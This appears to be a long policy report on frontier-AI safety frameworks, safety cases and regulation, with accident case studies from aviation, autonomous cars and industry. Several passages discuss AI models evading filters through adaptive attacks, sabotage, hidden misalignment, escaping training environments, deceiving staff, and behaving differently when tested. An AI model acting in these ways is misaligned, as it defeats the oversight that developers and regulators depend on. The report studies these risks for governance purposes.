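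GovAI gives the new version qualified support because it thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Both seem right. A promise that a company can't keep gives false comfort, but withdrawing it doesn't reduce the risk and makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has fallen short.

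### What each instrument obliges a developer to do

Lawmakers have built on company frameworks. The resulting rules differ in whether they require a developer to publish a plan, follow it, justify that the remaining risk is acceptable, or apply measures specified by someone else.

| Instrument | Publish a plan | Follow it | Justify the risk | Apply named measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
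| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Must report notable deviations | Yes, but the company judges | Few | Voluntary; version 3.4 |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | Own promise | Yes, but the company judges | Few | Voluntary; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Own promise | Yes, but the company judges | Recommended security levels | Voluntary; third version dates from September 2025 |
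| EU code of practice | To the regulator, with public summaries where needed | Yes | Yes, to the regulator | A list of security measures, with substitutes allowed | Optional to sign; regulator's powers began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly reporting and whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |

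SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But no official has to approve the framework, and a developer may change it by publishing the new version with a justification. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied, which gives companies some reason to promise less.

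Developers also have a reason to keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious ones, because a regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

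The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was goal-based because it specified an outcome rather than a method, and a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, although New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require a published safety framework and a "system card", which describes a model's capabilities and risks.

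The EU code of practice comes closest to goal-based regulation in the British sense. A company that signs it may proceed with a model only if it has determined the systemic risks "to be acceptable", using criteria that it sets in advance and must justify. The company sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are binding, and the code is a recognised way to show compliance with them. The code's security measures work like the "required" prompts in UL 4600, because a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

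The drafters also tried to prevent box-ticking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the code states that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important". Purposive interpretation means reading a duty in light of its aim, so a developer can't easily defend a plan that fits the wording but misses the aim. This creates uncertainty, since developers may learn what a duty means only when the AI Office disagrees with them.

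Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The framework's third version extends such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The US federal government has so far added only voluntary commitments, in an accord that six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

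### Three ways to argue that a frontier model is safe

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case showing that the developer followed its framework must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for example why a model just below a capability threshold is safe to release.

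The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use:

- Claim: the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷ per year.
  - Claim: the developer has identified the ways in which it could do so.
    - Evidence: a risk identification report, checked by outsiders.
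  - Claim: each of them requires an ability beyond a certain red line.
    - Evidence: consultation with experts on where the lines lie.
  - Claim: the model does not cross the lines, even allowing for a year of better prompting and tools.
    - Evidence: capability tests, outside attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and forecasts of improvement.

Nobody could support the top claim by observation, because by the 3/n rule that would take 30 million years without such an event. The argument therefore has to rely on what the model can't do, and the tests of this are its weakest part. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out its research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI could no longer use this argument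 for Astra and cyberattacks.

A developer can instead argue that its safeguards are good enough. If the risk is misuse, it needs evidence that attackers can't reliably get round the filters or steal the model. Anthropic's policy mentions attacks by its own testers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence about real threats. If the risk is the model's own behaviour, the developer needs evidence that monitoring and restricted access would stop harmful actions in time.

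The safety argument is weakest against attackers who can adapt. Suppose three layers of filters and monitors each miss a hypothetical 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets through. An attacker who can try 1,000 times then has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer bans the account first. If the layers use similar models and the same disguise fools all of them, nearly one request in ten may get through. The radar testers could assume that traffic does not look for weaknesses in the processor, but an AI developer can't assume this about attackers. Anthropic says it cannot give guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

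The third argument is that the model can be trusted not to cause harm even if it is able to. The evidence comes from its training, its behaviour in many situations, and sometimes its internal workings. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well in use.

Real cases mix the three kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about sabotage in eight numbered claims. Claim 1, about ability, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, about trust, is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Claims 5 and 6 are mainly about safeguards, and claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

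Claim 3 rests on four sub-claims, each weaker than the claim itself. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adverse training and a review of the actual training each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they are reasonably independent. If the odds of misalignment start at even and each piece divides them by three, four independent pieces bring them to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four depend on the same tests, they count as one piece, and the probability is still 25%. A reviewer should therefore check what the four have in common before assessing the strength of each.

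Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are sceptical of the third argument in particular. They explain that engineers of critical systems often have to show fewer than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They prefer to place little trust in the model and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software. They concede that a guard often needs AI to perceive what is going on, so some trust in AI remains. This approach is easier to apply to an agent with access to a few computer systems than to a chatbot that advises millions of people, because it is hard to specify what a chatbot's guard should block.

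### OpenAI's review stages

Most frameworks first focused on the decision to release a model. But a model can cause harm earlier, for instance by breaking out of its test environment during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when new abilities emerge at each new level of capability.

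OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage, and safety cases are now part of the process. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed environment. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

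The document also contains some quite prescriptive rules. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could check both quickly. Compliance with them doesn't show that a model is safe, since a well-contained model could still deceive the staff who use it later. OpenAI has fixed rules for containment, where engineers know what closing a connection does, but it relies on argument to assess the model's intentions, for which nobody has an equivalent rule.

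As with Anthropic's risk reports, the company reviews its own case. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, an independent party would normally review the case before it reaches the board or a regulator. They also list the capacity to review such cases among the main things still missing.

### Scores for published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

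Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies did not state numerically how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. UL 4600 shares the first gap, since it sets no risk acceptance criterion. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does set one, 10⁻⁷. However, a company could raise its score by publishing a number it cannot measure, as Anthropic once did with its sixfold buffer.

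The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with a vague framework could still be careful. They predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety as a whole and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers also considered matters such as military contracts, so its grades are not directly comparable with scores for frameworks.

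### Should principles turn into rules?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for starting with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, rather than rules, which might prescribe a particular test protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but the paper's objections to them are largely those that Cullen raised about offshore platforms. Principles suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour to demand. The paper therefore recommends that lawmakers begin with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build the regulator's expertise. Regulation should then probably become more rule-based as safety practices mature.

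The argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The first two assumptions are hard to dispute. The third repeats the premise behind SW01, that the innovator knows best, and it leaves out incentives. Anthropic said it loosened its own policy because a company may know what caution requires and still be unable to act on it while competitors race ahead. If so, a rule that binds every developer could help even when it is cruder than what the best developer would choose for itself.

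Enforcement is a second difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, warns that the precise meaning of the framework's terms determines "whether anything is enforceable". The proposal requires a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. This fairly specific rule would therefore still depend on the evaluator having enough staff. The Institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of waiting for a private industry of assessors.

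The developers now ask for binding law too, though not always the same kind. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have mitigated them, and answer to an agency that can act on the results. The agency would be the outside judge that voluntary frameworks lack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for evaluators who work inside the companies and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability, along with industry-led standards. Both companies would help shape the rules they are asking for, and can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

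Companies have not followed the path that Schuett and colleagues recommended. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time", but since 2023 its requirements for safeguards have moved from lists of measures towards arguments that the safeguards are adequate. American law has adopted the flexible part of the proposal but little of the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues treated as a condition for relying on principles.

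## How do safety arguments fail, and who catches the failure?

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed about eighteen months earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his report, the Nimrod Review, in October 2009. Much of the later debate about the value of safety arguments refers to it.

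### What went wrong with the Nimrod case

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, gives the physical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed pipe carrying hot air from one engine to another. According to the summary of the Review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this pipe and a later modification for in-flight refuelling were serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

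The safety case was the best opportunity to find them. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate.

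The Review found that BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and had not told the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself. In the hazard log, it wrongly rated the fire risk from the hot pipe, the hazard that proved fatal, as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read the reports.

According to Haddon-Cave, nobody objected because everyone already believed the conclusion. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so people assumed it was "safe anyway", and writing the case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", in the words Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes from the Review. Such a record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fuel fire. By the formula used for the radar processor, this shows with 95% confidence only that such fires happen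 less than once in 100,000 hours. Even that holds only if the risk stays constant, but seals age and engineers add equipment.

### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect test results that support this and explain away those that don't. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and should start while they can still change the design.

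Safety arguments can also fail because they are written too late, as British defence contractors had already found. Once the design is complete, an engineer can't easily recommend moving a hot pipe and is tempted to argue that it is fine where it is. The problem has persisted since the Nimrod. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that developers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, to document decisions they have already made. The notation shows the structure of an argument but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

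Haddon-Cave also complained that many safety cases were too long and obscure for the people who operated the equipment, and that companies routinely paid outsiders to write them. He found that auditors checked that the process had taken place without asking whether the conclusions were true.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was simply a bad one. Haddon-Cave partly supports this. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that "proper skill, care and attention" would have revealed the fire risks and saved the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the operators write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

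This reply is only partly convincing. The hazard existed long before anyone wrote the safety case, so abolishing safety cases would not have removed it. But a large manufacturer, a ministry and an independent adviser produced a bad case despite having the time and money to produce a good one. In his speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the deeper causes "organizational and managerial". If so, a standard that requires a safety argument also depends on the organisation being willing to hear that its argument is wrong, which no clause in the standard can guarantee.

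Confirmation bias can affect prescribed tests as well as safety cases, because engineers want to pass the tests they are given. But whoever wrote the test chose the pass mark in advance, whereas someone writing a safety case often chooses both the evidence and the standard for judging it.

### When the hazard is not on the list

A checklist usually fails because the developer satisfies every item but the items don't address the hazard. For example, the British rules that applied to the *Titanic* dated from 1894 and set the number of lifeboats by the size of the ship. The scale stopped at "10,000 tons and upwards", for which a ship needed 16 boats. The *Titanic* was over 46,000 tons and carried 20, so an inspector who counted the boats would have had no reason to object. They had room for 1,178 people, and about 2,200 were on board.

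After such an accident, regulators add the missing item to the rules, and every later ship benefits. A failed safety case is harder to learn from because the error is in one company's reasoning about one product. A ministry can order a better analysis of the Nimrod's pipes, but that does not correct the false assumptions in another aircraft's safety case.

Checklists are particularly weak against accidents in which every part works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent accidents to unexpected interactions between such parts, and say engineers often overlook these interactions because they define the system too narrowly. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), tries to include the people and organisations around the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine learning system for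 monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. A developer could use STPA to find hazards for a safety case, so Leveson's criticism doesn't require choosing between them.

### Writing down the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes defeaters part of the safety case. Chen and colleagues explain that the developer must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as residual risk. The method also uses "side claims", which state what must be true for a step in the reasoning to work.

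Assurance 2.0 also limits each step in an argument to one of five kinds. An author can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, calculate it from other quantities or support it with evidence. This restriction makes missing side claims easier to spot. If an author splits "the aircraft is safe from fire" into one claim for each compartment, the step needs a side claim that the list of compartments is complete and that a fire can't start from an interaction between two of them.

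In an invented example of a defeater, a robotaxi company wants its car to pull over to the kerb after a minor collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

- Claim: after a minor collision, pulling over is safer than staying in the lane.
  - Argument: pulling over removes the car from the path of traffic.
  - Side claim: nobody is underneath the car when it moves.
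    - Evidence: the car pulls over only after an impact to its side, and a person hit from the side will not be underneath.
    - Defeater: the software may mistake a frontal impact with a person for a side impact.

1. **Record it.** An engineer enters the defeater against the side claim. Until someone resolves it, nobody may use the side claim to support the release of the car.
2. **Try to prove it.** Testers stage 200 frontal collisions with dummies, and the software classifies all of them correctly. By the 3/n rule, the error rate for collisions of this kind is below 1.5%. But in every test the dummy walked in front of the car. Someone asks how else a person might end up there, so the testers stage 20 collisions in which another vehicle throws the dummy into the car's path. The software gets six of them wrong.
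3. **Change the claim or the design.** The defeater is correct, so the company withdraws the side claim. The car will now stay where it is after any contact that could involve a person, until somebody has checked underneath it.
4. **Look for defeaters to the new design.** A car waiting in the lane may still be hit from behind. The company adds warning lights and estimates that two in every 1,000 such stops will lead to a low-speed collision. A named manager accepts this as residual risk.

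Without the defeater, the 200 successful tests would have looked like strong evidence. The important question came from someone trying to prove the software wrong. Assurance 2.0 can require people to ask such questions, but it can't ensure that they think of the right ones. An author under pressure can also record a few weak defeaters that are easy to refute. A reviewer should therefore check how many of the recorded defeaters led to a change in the design or the argument. If none of forty did, the authors probably weren't trying to find problems.

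Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. They propose a template that divides development into requirements, testing and the period after launch, and prompts the author to consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment at each stage. This brings back some advantages of a checklist, but also the risk that authors fill in every box without much thought.

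Waymo uses tables that set counter-arguments beside the claims they challenge. A table is easier to read than a diagram with hundreds of boxes, and readers can easily spot an empty cell in the counter-argument column. But the company that wants to launch the car still fills in the table, so the format mainly helps authors who are already honest.

Another remedy is for the author to state their confidence in each claim. This exposes strong conclusions that rest on weak evidence. Some researchers also calculate the confidence in the top claim from the confidence in the claims below it. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that they can produce implausible results. The techniques' supporters had mostly relied on worked examples in which the answer looked reasonable, and had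 rarely run controlled experiments. Using the numbers to find the weakest claim is safer than using the final figure to approve a product.

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. This may be possible for a simple braking routine, but it's hard to see how the developer of a pedestrian detector could achieve it, since the detector might fail in an unfamiliar situation during any week on the road.

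### Can reviewers tell a good argument from a bad one?

All these remedies assume that someone can recognise a flaw in a written argument. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in a safety case and counting how many of them reviewers find, but very little evidence of this kind has been published. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, which shows that such errors survive in finished documents but not how often reviewers catch them.

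The closest recent evidence concerns research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether experienced AI safety researchers agree about which AI-written proposals are good, and whether AI models agree with them. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the other pair, so researchers could not raise it by persuading their partners.

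Agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% among judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident. The final test kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. A stricter measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92. So the 77% applies to the easier cases, and experts agree far less about the rest. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Such errors are easy to fix, which is a good reason to let assessors talk to each other before they decide.

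The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the score of a judge who tosses a coin has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so 60% is only about 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Two other recent models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, but warn that so few pairs make it hard to compare one model with another.

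Reviewing a research proposal differs from reviewing a safety case, but both involve judging whether a plan addresses a problem that nobody has solved. The result is therefore a reason not to give an AI model the final decision on a safety argument, although agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of being right. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot unsound methods in machine learning proposals, found a persistent bias towards optimism, which is a second reason. A reviewer with that bias would have been little help with the Nimrod safety case. A model could still help by suggesting defeaters for people to investigate, since a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review of the risk assessment by the company's own model, Claude, which makes sense as an extra source of objections but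 not as an independent check.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

A capable outside reviewer can find some flaws in a safety argument by reading it carefully. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In May 2026 it examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

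The flaw in the August report was harder to see from outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

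A difference of 0.03 hardly matters in itself, but two was also the figure in Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress. In the private version, Anthropic expressed real doubt about whether it was above or below two, but it left that doubt out of the public sentence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so it did not support Anthropic's public statement about that threshold.

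METR published its own estimate the same day and was more open about the uncertainty. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public measurement, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for the training run.

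The public can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October, but METR did not try out the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could list what was missing and say which conclusions depended on it, but they wrote that readers had to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) points out that the redactions cover the reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version.

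Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because developers could use evidence about what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the information secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full report. A government agency with a duty of secrecy could routinely obtain full reports, as regulators already do with confidential files on medical devices.

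The terms of a review also affect what outsiders can learn from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report, about misaligned models, and relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers know this only because the review was published. If a company vetoed a critical review, outsiders might never learn that it existed.

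### Cruise and the missing facts

METR knew what it could not publish. Regulators are in a worse position when a company leaves out a fact they don't know to ask about. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres (20 feet) underneath it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The worked defeater above draws on this accident, so it was written with hindsight.

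Over the next day Cruise told journalists about the human driver and the first impact but not about the dragging. Its staff met regulators and played a video of the whole event, expecting them to see the dragging for themselves. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published in January 2024, internet problems interrupted the video in some of these meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive them.

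California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The initial collision might have been the human driver's fault, but the second movement showed that the car could injure someone after it had safely stopped. Anyone assessing Cruise's argument for how its cars behave after a crash needed that fact most, but could not have learned it by reviewing the argument, however skillfully.

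Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written crash report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The false report was much easier to prosecute than a weak safety argument about pulling over would have been, because a federal order specified which crashes companies had to report and what they had to include.

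## What evidence is there that either approach reduces accidents?

The Nimrod and Cruise accidents show how safety arguments fail, but we can't infer from them whether industries that rely on such arguments have more accidents than industries that rely on prescribed measures. Little research addresses that question, and none of the main studies compares the two approaches directly. The best evidence is that pollution fell for some years after American states made factories analyse and plan for their own risks.

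A fair test would compare similar firms, some of which switched from one kind of rule to the other on a known date. It would also need an outcome common enough to measure. Suppose an offshore oil industry had one disaster every 20 years under its old rules. By the formula used for the radar processor, it would take about 60 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that new rules had lowered the rate. Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as gas leaks, and have to assume that what prevents leaks also helps prevent disasters.

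The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns against judging rules by rare events. A long period without a catastrophe may convince a regulator that ineffective rules work, and a single catastrophe may discredit rules that had reduced the risk.

### Two worldviews

In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, McDermid and Rae (2012) attribute the preference for goals or prescription to different "worldviews", the assumptions and expectations that people bring to regulation. For example, someone who assumes that developers understand their products better than any committee, and will use their freedom responsibly, has good reason to prefer goals. The case for prescription is stronger for someone who expects developers to cut corners or thinks a committee already knows what works.

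McDermid and Rae asked whether these worldviews are purely subjective or whether evidence could favour one of them. They reached no definitive conclusion, but indicated how to look for such evidence. They claim that goal-based regulation brings benefits if the assumptions behind it hold and has pitfalls if they don't. There may be no general answer, because the same assumptions can be true of aircraft makers and false of small firms that have never employed a safety engineer.

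### Gas leaks after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore industry is an obvious place to look for evidence because it moved from prescriptive rules to safety cases in 1993. But deaths are a poor measure of the change's effect, because so many people died in the Piper Alpha disaster that a comparison of deaths before and after 1993 mostly depends on whether a disaster happened to occur in each period.

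Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, used hydrocarbon releases instead. These are escapes of oil or gas, which can ignite, as one did on Piper Alpha. Operators reported 4,294 of them between 1992 and 2012, or about 215 a year, and 192 were major. The researchers grouped installations by type, age, location and water depth, and modelled the number of releases per installation from 1995 to 2011. The rate fell by 3.2% a year on average. Over 16 years that compounds to

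0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.59

or a fall of about 41%. (The paper also gives a total fall of 21%, but this seems to misread a drop of 0.21 releases a year in each group as a percentage.)

Acheampong and colleagues take the decline as a sign that companies and the regulator were committed to the aims of the safety case regime. The data are too weak to show that the regime caused the decline. The model covers no years before 1993 and no similar installations under different rules, and the researchers had no figures for maintenance spending or inspections. When they add the oil price to the model, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.8% a year and is no longer statistically significant. A second model, which allows for more variation between groups, still estimates a fall of about 5% a year with the oil price included, but this is not statistically significant either.

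The timing is a further problem, because most of the improvement came more than ten years after the new rules. In the year-by-year results, the release rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then dropped, and was 42% lower by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 jumps to nearly five times the 1995 rate, which is hard to reconcile with the rest.) By the time the rate dropped, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had set specific targets for reducing major and significant releases from 2001, according to its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*. The drop may have been due to these targets rather than the safety cases. But companies may also have met the targets more easily because their safety cases had already identified the critical equipment.

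Official reviews don't establish whether either approach reduces accidents. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) drew on five studies, but appeared only two years after the regulations took effect. A later UK government review of the 2015 version of the regulations quantified the costs but discussed the benefits only qualitatively.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

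The strongest study design comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws on toxic chemicals that required each factory to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not require particular measures or pollution levels. This is close to safety case regulation, except that factories did not have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

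*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. In a simplified example with invented figures, average releases fall from 100 tonnes to 60 in the states with the law and from 100 to 80 in the others. The law's estimated effect is then 20 tonnes, not 40, because releases would probably have fallen by the other 20 anyway. The offshore study had no such comparison group.

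Plants subject to the laws reduced their releases by roughly 30% more than other plants, but Bennear could no longer detect a difference after about six years. The first round of planning may have uncovered most of the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or buying less solvent. The Transportation Research Board cites her study among those suggesting that planning can turn into a paperwork exercise. A train's safety case has to stay accurate for the train's thirty-year life, which is much longer than this effect lasted.

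The comparison is imperfect because states chose whether to pass such a law, and those that did may have cared more about pollution in other ways. Many states also ran voluntary pollution prevention programmes, which appear to have reduced the average facility's annual releases by 11–15%. The study could have wrongly attributed some of that reduction to planning laws. It also measures releases by weight, though a kilogram of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

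### Hazard plans in meat plants

A 1996 US Department of Agriculture rule took the same approach to food safety. It required meat and poultry plants to write a plan based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant identifies the steps where it can control contamination, such as chilling the carcasses. It sets a limit for each step, such as a maximum temperature, and records whether it stays within the limit.

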